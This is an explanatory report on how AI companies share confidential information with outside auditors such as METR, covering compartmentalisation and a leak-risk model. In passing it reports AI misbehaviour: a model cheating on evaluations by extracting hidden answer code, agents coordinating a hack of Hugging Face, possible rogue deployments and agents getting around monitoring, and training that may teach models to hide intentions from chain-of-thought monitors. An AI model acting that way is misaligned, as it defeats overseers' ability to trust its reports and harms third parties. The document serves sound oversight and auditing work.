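# Confidentiality and information-sharing with third-party AI auditors

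## What outside auditors of AI companies do and what they need to see

A third-party AI auditor is an organization outside an AI company that checks the company's claims about its models or assesses the risks those models pose. Most of the work concerns "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time, and the few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Auditors test models before release, review companies' reports arguing that a model is safe enough, attack the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and investigate incidents. For most of this work, they need to see things the company does not make public.

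### Who the auditors are

The field is small. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names four of the organisations outside government: Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR); Apollo Research, which tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend); Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity; and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing for safety and security. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release and signed voluntary testing agreements with developers.

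METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free model time that they provide. The 2026 entries in METR's *Updates* include three weeks spent trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring, a similar exercise at OpenAI, tests of new models from both companies before release, and reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports.

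METR has said that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots of what an audit might involve. In June 2026, METR (2026) said that readers should not take its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

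Some researchers would reserve the word "audit" for something stricter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". The paper places the best current practice at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. The looser sense is the useful one for questions of confidentiality, because METR holds companies' secrets while checking their claims, and those secrets are just as exposed whether or not the work is called an audit.

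### Access to a model and information about a company

An auditor may need both access to the model and information about the company. Access lets the auditor give the model questions and tasks and study its responses, and can range from queries alone to full inspection of the model's internals. The information covers what the company has done and plans to do, such as how it trained the model, where it uses the model in its own work, what has gone wrong there, what monitoring would catch the next failure, and when it plans to release the model.

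For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model and the raw chain of thought, which is the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and told it about incidents inside the company.

Model access alone was not enough for METR to judge how capable the model was, even though capability is what such access should best reveal. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task (in human working hours) at which a model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval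 from 13 to 11,400, if it discarded those attempts. METR regarded none of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores, for which it relied on OpenAI.

Other questions require company information from the start. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR split the question into means, motive and opportunity. Auditors can learn a good deal about means and something about motive by testing a model, but opportunity depends on the company's safeguards, which they can't discover by querying the model. The four companies therefore supplied their most capable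 internal models, as well as non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their work was progressing. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

Auditors may need to work on a company's premises to investigate an incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI for six days. They were there to independently understand how OpenAI's agents had behaved during an incident in which the agents coordinated a multi-day hack of another company, Hugging Face.

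Auditors who test a model before launch incidentally learn that it exists and can guess roughly when it will be released. METR (2026) puts the capabilities of unreleased models, the timing of their evaluation and the name of the developer in its most restricted category of confidential information.

### A claim that testing cannot settle

Auditors most clearly need information from a company when they are checking a claim about how it trained a model. Companies read their models' chains of thought to look for bad intentions, which works only if training has not taught the model to keep those intentions out of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts. If the scoring includes the chain of thought and penalizes bad plans, the model may learn to stop making such plans, or it may learn to stop writing them down.

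A tester who reads ten thousand chains of thought and finds nothing wrong cannot tell from that result whether the model has no problems or has learned to hide them well. Reading ten thousand more would not help much. It would help to check the company's code and records, which show whether the model's reward ever depended on its chain of thought.

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carried little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR first sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic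 meant to mislead anyone, and it seems not to have known about the problem until METR's follow-up. An attestation, a company's formal statement given in place of the underlying evidence, can therefore be wrong even when the company is honest.

That knowledge still had gaps. In its April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

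Someone with access to the training records, which outsiders can't inspect through a chat window, could have found the error with little effort. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is chain of thought) estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught it, provided the inspector knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same inspection would miss an error that rare about 99 times in 100.

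OpenAI made a similar mistake and tried to show from the evidence available afterwards that it had done little harm. Its staff found that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the affected graders' scores, and that a standard measure of how well a model can be monitored stayed fairly constant through the training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says that the evidence removed about 80% of the added worry. The remaining worry concerns rare effects. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those cases, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while both of OpenAI's tests still showed no problem.

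Whether such faint pressure could matter depends on the total amount of training. OpenAI's staff knew that number but left it out because it is commercially sensitive, even though Redwood's reviewer considered it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's other main questions after seeing a draft.

### Who has a stake in secrecy

AI companies have the most obvious reason for confidentiality. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, report that companies fear leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering, tampering, and theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Some of these concerns are commercial, and some involve public safety, since a stolen model may end up with criminals or a hostile state. The commercial concerns have a basis too. When METR compared Anthropic's full 2025 risk report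 with the public version, it agreed that the missing details of training methods and internal research would plausibly have helped competitors.

The auditor's interests are more mixed, because it wants to be invited back. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of its four-company pilot and smaller judgement calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. That is a reasonable rule for any author, but it is harder to trust when the author needs the company's goodwill.

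An auditor must also keep some information secret, including from the company it audits. A test loses much of its value once a model has trained on it, so Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. Developers can help by removing from their training data any text that contains a canary string, a unique marker that identifies the text as test material. METR put one at the end of its 2025 review of Anthropic's report.

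Company publications give the public only partial grounds for trust. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Publications can also contain small errors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but did not think the report adequately supported it. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could not easily have known this. Readers of METR's review must still rely on METR for whatever it saw in confidence, so they need to know what it saw and who could cut text from the review.

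### Kinds of secret, and the problem of sharing them

A company's non-public information can be compartmentalised or non-compartmentalised. The company restricts compartmentalised information to a named group of its staff who need it. METR, for example, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. Most staff, or most technical staff, can see non-compartmentalised information. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the company's answers to the 2025 checklist, which would make those answers non-compartmentalised.

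Redaction means removing a passage from a document before others see it, with or without marking the gap. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview marks its gaps with footnotes stating that the company has removed some content to protect intellectual property. Anonymisation means publishing a fact without identifying whom it concerns, as when a report on four companies says that "one developer" had a certain kind of incident.

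An auditor with more information can do a better check, but every additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. Hurel and colleagues describe a standoff in which developers restrict access over security concerns and evaluators go without the information they need. Rules have not resolved this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but there is no agreement on what "sufficient" means. Brundage and colleagues point out that the problem is hardly new, since companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. But those arrangements have had time to become established, while AI companies and their auditors are still working theirs out case by case.

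Companies and auditors also have to decide how many of the auditor's staff can see confidential material. When METR began its 2025 review, Anthropic shared the draft report with only a small team there. The two later agreed that METR could discuss it with the rest of its core staff. More people could then look for weak steps in the report's argument, which covered nine separate routes to sabotage, but the risk of a leak also grew.

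## How AI companies limit what their own staff know

AI companies had to decide how widely to share secrets among their own staff before they had to decide what to share with auditors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023) that if everyone at a 1,000-person company knew every secret, he could guarantee that the company had both a leaker and a spy. Anthropic was much smaller than that at the time, but it had 1,300 staff by 2025, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has grown faster. An engineer who left the company in mid-2025 recalls in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that it went from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in about a year. Any secret shared with all staff would have had roughly three times as many holders by the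 end of that year.

### How a compartment works

A company sets up a compartment by naming a project and listing the people who need to work on it. Only people on the list can open the project's documents and code, join its chat channels or attend its meetings. A codename lets those people book a room or ask for computing time without telling everyone else what the work is. METR uses animal codenames for the same purpose.

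Access logs record who opened which file and when. After a leak, security staff can start with the people who opened the document rather than everyone who had access to it. Logs don't record conversations, so some companies also restrict where staff may discuss a project.

Anthropic has applied the idea to what Amodei calls compute multipliers, changes to a model's architecture that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as more computing power. He told Patel that only the people who need to know about a given multiplier know about it. Very few people could therefore leak all of them, though more could leak one. Such compartments do more to limit the size of a leak than to prevent leaks. If 20 groups of ten people each hold one secret, any of the 200 people could still leak something, but a typical leaker would give away one secret instead of all 20.

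Limits on what staff know matter most for secrets small enough to remember. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights. The company's fuller report on the same measures adds limits on how fast data can leave its network. These limits help protect a large model's weights because the file is enormous and takes a long time to copy out, but they don't stop an employee from sharing an idea from memory. Amodei said that some of what goes into training a model is like "a one line equation".

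### What the companies say and what the press reports

Most of the public evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself. Amodei's account dates from 2023, when the measures were a few months old, and he declined to give details that might help an adversary. The company's later statements are more specific but mainly concern model weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a 2025 version of the company's safety policy, which promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk and put "sophisticated" insider risk out of scope for that level of protection. These terms are misleading because they refer to access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it for a limited time. The policy shows how Anthropic classifies staff by their access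 to weights, but gives little indication of who can read a research plan.

The main evidence about OpenAI is a *Financial Times* report of 8 July 2025, which relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

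OpenAI uses a system called "information tenting", which gives staff access only to the projects they are cleared for (The Decoder, *OpenAI is ramping up security*). McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* (2025) reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. McKay also describes fingerprint scanners on some rooms, computers that never connect to the internet, and a rule that no system may reach an outside network without explicit approval. These articles all draw on the same newspaper report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

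*Reflections on OpenAI*, which is independent of that report, describes looser controls. It mentions a handful of Slack workspaces with different permissions and says the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. But it also describes one giant shared code repository and experienced engineers who moved to a new team the day after someone asked for them. The two accounts could both be right, since its author was an engineer on Codex, a coding product, and a company may tightly restrict information about a few research projects while leaving most product work open.

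Meta has confirmed little about TBD Lab, its most secretive group, beyond its size. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in September 2025 that the lab, which develops Meta's next models, had "a few dozen" researchers and engineers (Reuters, *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers*, 2025). The newspaper Mint, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the lab's area required special badges and that the internal organisation chart hid its members' names but showed others in the same organisation. In *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Huang describes two layers of security around Meta's wider AI lab.

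*I saw Meta's new AI lab* (2025), published in the newsletter Sources, confirms that the lab has badge access and describes a couple of dozen researchers working near Mark Zuckerberg's desk. The journalist who visited also walked past whiteboards that might have shown plans for the next model, but could not decipher them. Badge readers do little to protect information from visitors the company lets in, a risk to consider before an auditor's first site visit.

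The evidence on Google DeepMind is thinner and concerns limits on publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* summarises another *Financial Times* report, in which current and former researchers complained that the company had made it harder to publish. Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. Withholding a paper from the public doesn't stop colleagues from reading the draft, so the complaints do not show how far Google DeepMind compartmentalises information among its staff.

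### How much an ordinary employee knows

Staff who belong to no special project still know a great deal that outsiders don't. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimates how much this knowledge is worth. He compares a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the usual access to private information, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn by some future date. He estimates that, for information that helps make AI go well, the job is as useful as a crystal ball that sees about 2.5 months ahead.

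Shlegeris also estimates that being a technical employee would close more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher, such as himself, and the company's chief executive. These are one researcher's guesses. He says he is not very sure of the 2.5 months, though company staff he asked gave a similar median, and he would like someone to survey this properly.

If the estimate of "more than half" is roughly right, an auditor could learn most of what matters by seeing what ordinary technical staff see, without access to any compartment. But Shlegeris already hears a lot from friends at AI companies, so an auditor with fewer such friends would start out knowing less. An auditor also needs answers to particular questions, and if the question is how the company trained its next model, the answer may lie entirely in what ordinary staff can't see.

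The 2.5 months measure how useful the information is for safety, which is very different from its value to a competitor. Shlegeris thinks that secrets about algorithms and architecture have been the least important kind for his purposes. No publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 seems important to him for understanding alignment. He most lacks knowledge of how companies train their models to behave well, what goes wrong and how they fix it. So the facts that an auditor most needs overlap only in part with those that a rival would most like to steal. For example, he thinks it may matter a good deal exactly how a company combines safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes its models more capable, and a rival would want that kind of detail too.

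One commenter on the post, who took no firm position on whether Shlegeris should change his mind, wrote that people inside the companies work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. The commenter added that many trade secrets have stayed out of public research, with far more passing between companies than reaching the public, but found this hard to reconcile with how close freely downloadable models had come to the best private ones. Another commenter pointed out that reading about experiments teaches less than running them, which would apply to an auditor who is briefed but cannot test anything.

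Shlegeris expects the gap between what employees and outsiders know to change. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training them, so employees have less of a head start. If one company gained a large lead, perhaps because its AI systems were speeding up its research, it could delay releases, leaving outsiders with the least information when they needed it most.

### The ten months before o1

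OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case of an AI company keeping a secret. By Shlegeris's count, the secret lasted ten months, from November 2023, by which time a project called Q* existed, to the model's release in September 2024. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought made the model much better at some kinds of task. That method has since shaped both what models can do and how researchers try to make them safe.

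Some of the information got out before the launch. The press knew the codename "Strawberry", and The Information's *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds* reported that the company had shown the model to US officials and was using it to develop another, called Orion. People who followed the news could tell that OpenAI had something, but they mostly didn't know how it worked or how good it was. A codename protects very little once reporters know it, but knowing the codename alone isn't enough to copy the method.

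Tenting may have helped OpenAI keep o1 secret, but the company seems to have been able to keep a secret for many months without the stricter version. It finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023, and kept the model's abilities largely secret, well before the security drive that the *Financial Times* described.

The company may also have misjudged what it was protecting. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. A company can also make the opposite mistake and guard something its rivals have worked out for themselves, which brings the drawbacks of secrecy without any benefit. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data, before DeepMind published them.

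OpenAI kept o1's secrets for much less time once the model was on sale. DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, about four months later. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, and DeepSeek has not commented. If the accusation is right, limits on which staff could discuss o1 would have made no difference, since the material came from the product. Companies also seem to keep new models secret for less time than they used to. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally.

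### What compartments cost

The most obvious drawback is that people can't do their jobs. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times* about OpenAI's system, which McKay says the company has since refined. *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, in City AM, adds that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, though nobody has published a measure of how much.

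*Reflections on OpenAI* suggests what a company could lose by restricting information internally. It describes research that grew from the bottom up, with small groups building prototypes and colleagues joining the ones that looked promising. The best research managers connected work going on in different places. All of this depends on people hearing about projects that aren't theirs. Openness didn't prevent duplicated effort, since three or four prototypes of Codex existed before OpenAI settled on one, but the people involved could find each other and merge their teams.

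Information that a company withholds from its staff can still leak to reporters. The same engineer regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally.

A more serious problem arises when the people who must judge a risk cannot see its source. Gomez and colleagues discuss this problem for internal auditors, employees who check a company's controls and report to its board. Under professional standards, these auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. If they see only written policies and procedures, they can confirm that a control exists and looks sensible, but not that anyone uses it. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

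The errors that exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's reward code illustrate how compartments could keep an AI company from noticing a mistake. Catching such an error requires someone who sees what the reward code received and knows why it should not include a chain of thought. If training records are restricted to a compartment that excludes the monitoring specialists, there may be no such person. There is no public evidence that compartments caused those errors or delayed their discovery. A company that wants to avoid the risk can add a safety researcher to each project's access list, though this means one more person knows about the project.

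Compartments also affect the answers that outside auditors get. The employee handling an audit may lack clearance for the project in question and may be passing on what a colleague said. An auditor who receives an attestation should therefore ask who supplied the answer and whether that person could see the records. METR asked that Anthropic's staff be able to read the company's checklist answers. Such access would help with the same problem, because an engineer who knows an answer is wrong can object only after seeing it.

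### Sorting an item before sharing it

Before sharing information with an auditor, a company should establish how tightly it already restricts that information among its own staff. The type of information gives a rough idea. Gomez and colleagues use four types, and for each they weigh the security risk of giving a reviewer access against what the reviewer loses without it.

| Type of information | Examples | Sensitivity | What a reviewer loses without it |
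|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | A clear view of who is responsible for what |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Moderate | The ability to judge whether controls have a sound design |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | Evidence of whether controls work in practice |
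| Technical | Model weights, logs, training procedures | Highest | Any assurance about the model, and much of it about the systems around the model |

These types are too broad for deciding individual cases. One incident record may be harmless while another contains instructions for getting past the company's monitoring. A better method is to break a document into separate facts and ask four questions about each fact.

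1. How many staff can see it? The answer should come from the permission system and include contractors. It should count everyone who can open the item, however few of them are supposed to know about it. If most technical staff are on the list, the item is non-compartmentalised, whatever the heading on the document says.

2. Does the company log access? A log lets security staff check the headcount and gives them somewhere to start after a leak. Without one, nobody can tell whether an obscure folder has had three readers or three hundred, and the company should assume that everyone who could open it has done so.

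3. How long will it stay valuable? It helps to write down a date or an event. A launch date stops being secret at the launch, and a flaw in monitoring loses most of its value to an attacker once engineers have fixed it. Without an expiry date, secrecy tends to continue out of habit. Amodei said in 2023 that he still had not published a document on scaling that he wrote around 2017, though he doubted it would tell anyone anything new.

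4. What could a rival do with it, and what could an attacker do? These need separate answers. A compute multiplier would save a rival money and be of little use to a criminal. A description of what triggers an alarm would help someone trying to avoid the alarm, and a rival might not bother to read it.

When many employees already know a dangerous fact, telling a few more people changes little, but the fact remains dangerous. If 2,000 employees know how to switch off a safeguard, the company should still be careful about telling anyone else, and should probably fix the safeguard too.

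Suppose a company wants to send an auditor a report about an AI agent that got around its monitoring. Most engineers already know that this happened, and the fact is embarrassing but useless to an attacker. Twelve people know the exact trick, which is dangerous until the company ships a fix next month. The agent ran on an unreleased model, whose name will be public at launch. In one paragraph, the company blames a training method that only the training group knows and that could help a rival for a year. If the company gives the whole report the confidentiality label that paragraph needs, the auditor may wait weeks to learn of an incident that most engineers already know about.

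## How much leak risk a few outside people add

Telling eight auditors about an incident that most of a company's engineers already know about seems to add very little risk. The company already runs the risk that one of 1,000 employees will talk to a friend, lose a laptop or leave for a rival, and the auditors raise the number of people who could leak to 1,008. OpenAI added eight employees about every day and a half in the year to mid-2025. The argument is that a company hiring at that pace can hardly object to eight auditors on grounds of secrecy.

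The argument applies only to non-compartmentalised information. It has some support, because some secrets that are widely known inside AI companies have already reached outsiders with no auditor involved. Shlegeris says that researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer what look to him like leaks of important proprietary information, and that he often gets good gossip about one company from friends at another.

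The conclusion is often right, but basic probability shows that the number of employees who know a secret matters less than the argument implies.

### A leak model with invented inputs

Let P be the chance that at least one insider leaks a secret within a year, and Q the chance that at least one outsider does. If insider and outsider leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the secret that year is (1 − P) × (1 − Q). The total leak risk is then P + (1 − P) × Q, of which the outsiders add (1 − P) × Q. Q is multiplied by 1 − P because an outsider's leak makes a difference only if no insider leaks.

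If each person has the same yearly chance p of leaking, independently of everyone else, then P = 1 − (1 − p)^n for n insiders. The table uses a p of 0.05% for insiders, or one person in 2,000 each year. For the eight outsiders, it shows two cases, the same 0.05% and a rate ten times as high. All of these inputs are illustrative.

| Insiders who know | Yearly chance per outsider | Leak risk without auditors | Leak risk with eight auditors | Added leak risk |
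|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39.4% | 39.6% | 0.24 points |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.40 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.9 points |

Going from 20 insiders to 1,000 cuts the risk the auditors add by only about two fifths, from 0.40 to 0.24 percentage points. To cut it by nine tenths, P would have to reach 90%, which at this rate takes about 4,600 insiders. With that many insiders, the secret will almost certainly leak within the year whatever the auditors do.

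The added risk depends far more on how careful the outsiders are than on how many employees know the secret. If each outsider is ten times as likely to leak, the added risk is nearly ten times as high, whether 20 or 1,000 employees know. A company deciding whether to brief an auditor would therefore learn more from asking how those eight people store their notes than from counting its own engineers who know the secret.

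The wide-knowledge argument does show that a company should treat leak risks consistently. Going from 39.4% to 39.6% is a relative increase of less than 1%, while going from 1.0% to 1.4% is a relative increase of 40%. A company that accepts a 39% risk so that its engineers can work without asking permission will struggle to explain why another 0.24 percentage points is too much to accept for an outside audit. It could fairly reply that it got 1,000 people's work in return for the 39%, and that it should judge the auditors by what they provide in return for the added risk. By saying this, the company concedes that the decision depends on what the audit is worth, so it can no longer refuse just because the information is secret.

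The added risk has a cost, however it compares with the existing risk. Suppose a secret is worth $1 billion to the company if it stays secret for the year. An added leak risk of 0.24 percentage points then has an expected cost of about $2.4 million, on top of what the company already expects to lose through its staff. If rivals have worked out most of the secret and only $50 million of value remains, the same added risk has an expected cost of about $120,000.

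Much depends on how much value the information would still lose in a leak, and wide knowledge of it inside the company suggests that there is less to lose. Companies tend to restrict access to what they most want to protect, so a fact that any engineer can look up is usually worth less to a rival than one that only 20 people know.

Secrets also lose value over time. Even if an engagement lasts only three weeks, the auditors will remember what they saw, so the exposure continues until the secret expires. At the illustrative rate, eight outsiders add about 0.04 points of leak risk for a launch date that the company shares six weeks ahead, and 0.24 for a training method that stays valuable for a year.

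### Where a rate per person could come from

A model of this kind is only as accurate as its value for p. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated p, the leak rate, from three real secrets that had come out. He wanted to find out whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated the leak rate from that.

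| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Misleading forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

The illustrative 0.05% is about twice the FBI figure and more than 100 times the other two. With the FBI figure, 1,000 insiders have a 21.7% chance of a leak within a year, and adding eight auditors raises it to 21.9%. With the PRISM figure, the insiders' risk is 0.4%, and the auditors add about 0.003 percentage points. As before, the auditors add little, but the absolute risk varies too much for a company to take its own number from this table.

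Grimes's formula also differs slightly from the one above. It treats the yearly chance that somebody leaks as a rate and puts it into an exponential, so the result for a single year cannot exceed 63%, however many people know. For 1,000 insiders at the illustrative rate, Grimes's formula gives 32.5% instead of 39.4%. For 20 insiders, the two formulas agree to within 0.1 percentage points.

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out a more serious error. The original equation was wrong whenever the number of people changed over time, and some of the paper's curves showed the chance of exposure falling as years passed, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over each moment. The results for groups of fixed size didn't change.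 Anyone who adapts the model to an audit should use the corrected version, because the number of people who know rises when the auditors arrive and doesn't fall when they leave. Another commenter objected that three data points, one of them more than 50 times the others, could not support any general value of p. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises a deeper objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that Grimes drew his rate only from secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that didn't, which would make the estimates too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people in a position to know, which would make the estimates too low. Grimes had chosen large headcounts deliberately, to get a lower bound. If only 300 of the agency's 30,000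 staff had known about PRISM, the estimate would rise a hundredfold to 0.04%, close to the illustrative figure. The available data can't show which bias is larger.

Hagen also discusses a criticism by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed these three secrets were not among those keeping them. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, uncovered fraud in the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that they all worked within the institutions concerned. Someone who is on no project's list may therefore come across an AI company's secret and leak it. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was a contractor, so one of Grimes's three estimates is already based on a leak by an outsider with inside access.

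Whitehurst and the others exposed what they saw as wrongdoing, a motive that mostly doesn't apply to AI companies' technical secrets. Hardly anyone would feel morally obliged to reveal an efficient way to train a model, though a rival might pay well for it. But an auditor who discovered that a company was hiding a serious danger would have much the same reason to talk as Whitehurst had. A company that treats every disclosure as the same kind of risk overlooks this difference.

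Public scandals are also a poor measure of how often private leaks happen. An engineer might describe a training method to a friend at another company, and the engineer's employer may never find out, even if the information saves the rival six months. Hagen makes a similar point about secrets told to friends and relatives, most of which nobody else hears about.

Conjecture, an AI company, applied this sort of arithmetic to itself in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which was meant to stop staff from spreading ideas that could speed up the development of powerful AI. The policy gives 99%, 95% and 90% as possible chances that any one person keeps all such secrets. The corresponding chances that 30 people all do so are 74%, 21% and 4%.

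If each person is 99% reliable, adding eight outsiders to Conjecture's 30 people raises the leak risk from 26% to 32%. At 90% reliability, the risk rises only from 96% to 98%, even though the eight outsiders alone would leak more often than not. Wide knowledge makes the auditors nearly harmless in the second case because someone on the staff has almost certainly leaked already, and few companies would want to rely on that argument.

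### Risks that a headcount misses

The formula counts eight auditors as eight separate risks, but they share an office, a file store and probably a chat system. An intruder who gets in may reach everything the team holds, whatever its size. Suppose such a break-in has a 2% chance each year, another invented number. The added risk for a secret that 1,000 employees know then rises from 0.24 percentage points to 1.45. Halving the team to four people would only lower it to 1.33. Companies that negotiate how many auditors may read a document could be working on the smallest part of the problem.

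The chance of a break-in also depends on what there is to steal, so an auditor with several clients is a more attractive target than one with a single client. METR (2026) reported that attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its systems in May 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from general business software in which one supplier exposed many customers. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that thieves had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of those companies' customer data. An auditor can limit the damage from a break-in by separating its clients' information internally, as METR does for sensitive projects.

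#### Auditors who work for rivals

An auditor may hold secrets from competing companies, as METR did while preparing its 2026 report on four of them. A breach at a shared auditor could expose all four companies, rather than the one that would have been exposed if each had briefed a different auditor.

Information can also pass between clients without a breach or any intention to leak. Suppose an auditor learns at one company that a certain training method makes a model's reasoning less trustworthy. The auditor would naturally ask the next company whether it uses that method. If the method is obscure, the staff learn from the question that somebody else has tried it and that it caused trouble. Conjecture restricts this sort of hint. Its policy treats even revealing the company's interest in an already published technique for training models faster as a presumptive hazard.

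To avoid revealing one client's secrets through questions to another, an auditor could write a single questionnaire before any company has answered and send it to all of them. This would weaken follow-up, and follow-up questions led Anthropic to find an error in its own account of training in 2025. The auditor could instead check unusual follow-up questions with a colleague who doesn't know the other clients' secrets. If that colleague would not have thought to ask a question, it may reveal another client's information.

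Some of this spillover would be welcome. If one company discovers that its reward code has been reading the chain of thought, the others ought to check theirs. A company could agree in advance to let the auditor share such lessons without naming their source, while keeping its methods for making models more capable confidential.

Staff who leave an AI company or its auditor take what they know with them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Their aim is to protect auditors' independence, but a gap of some months would also let many secrets become outdated before the people who know them join a rival.

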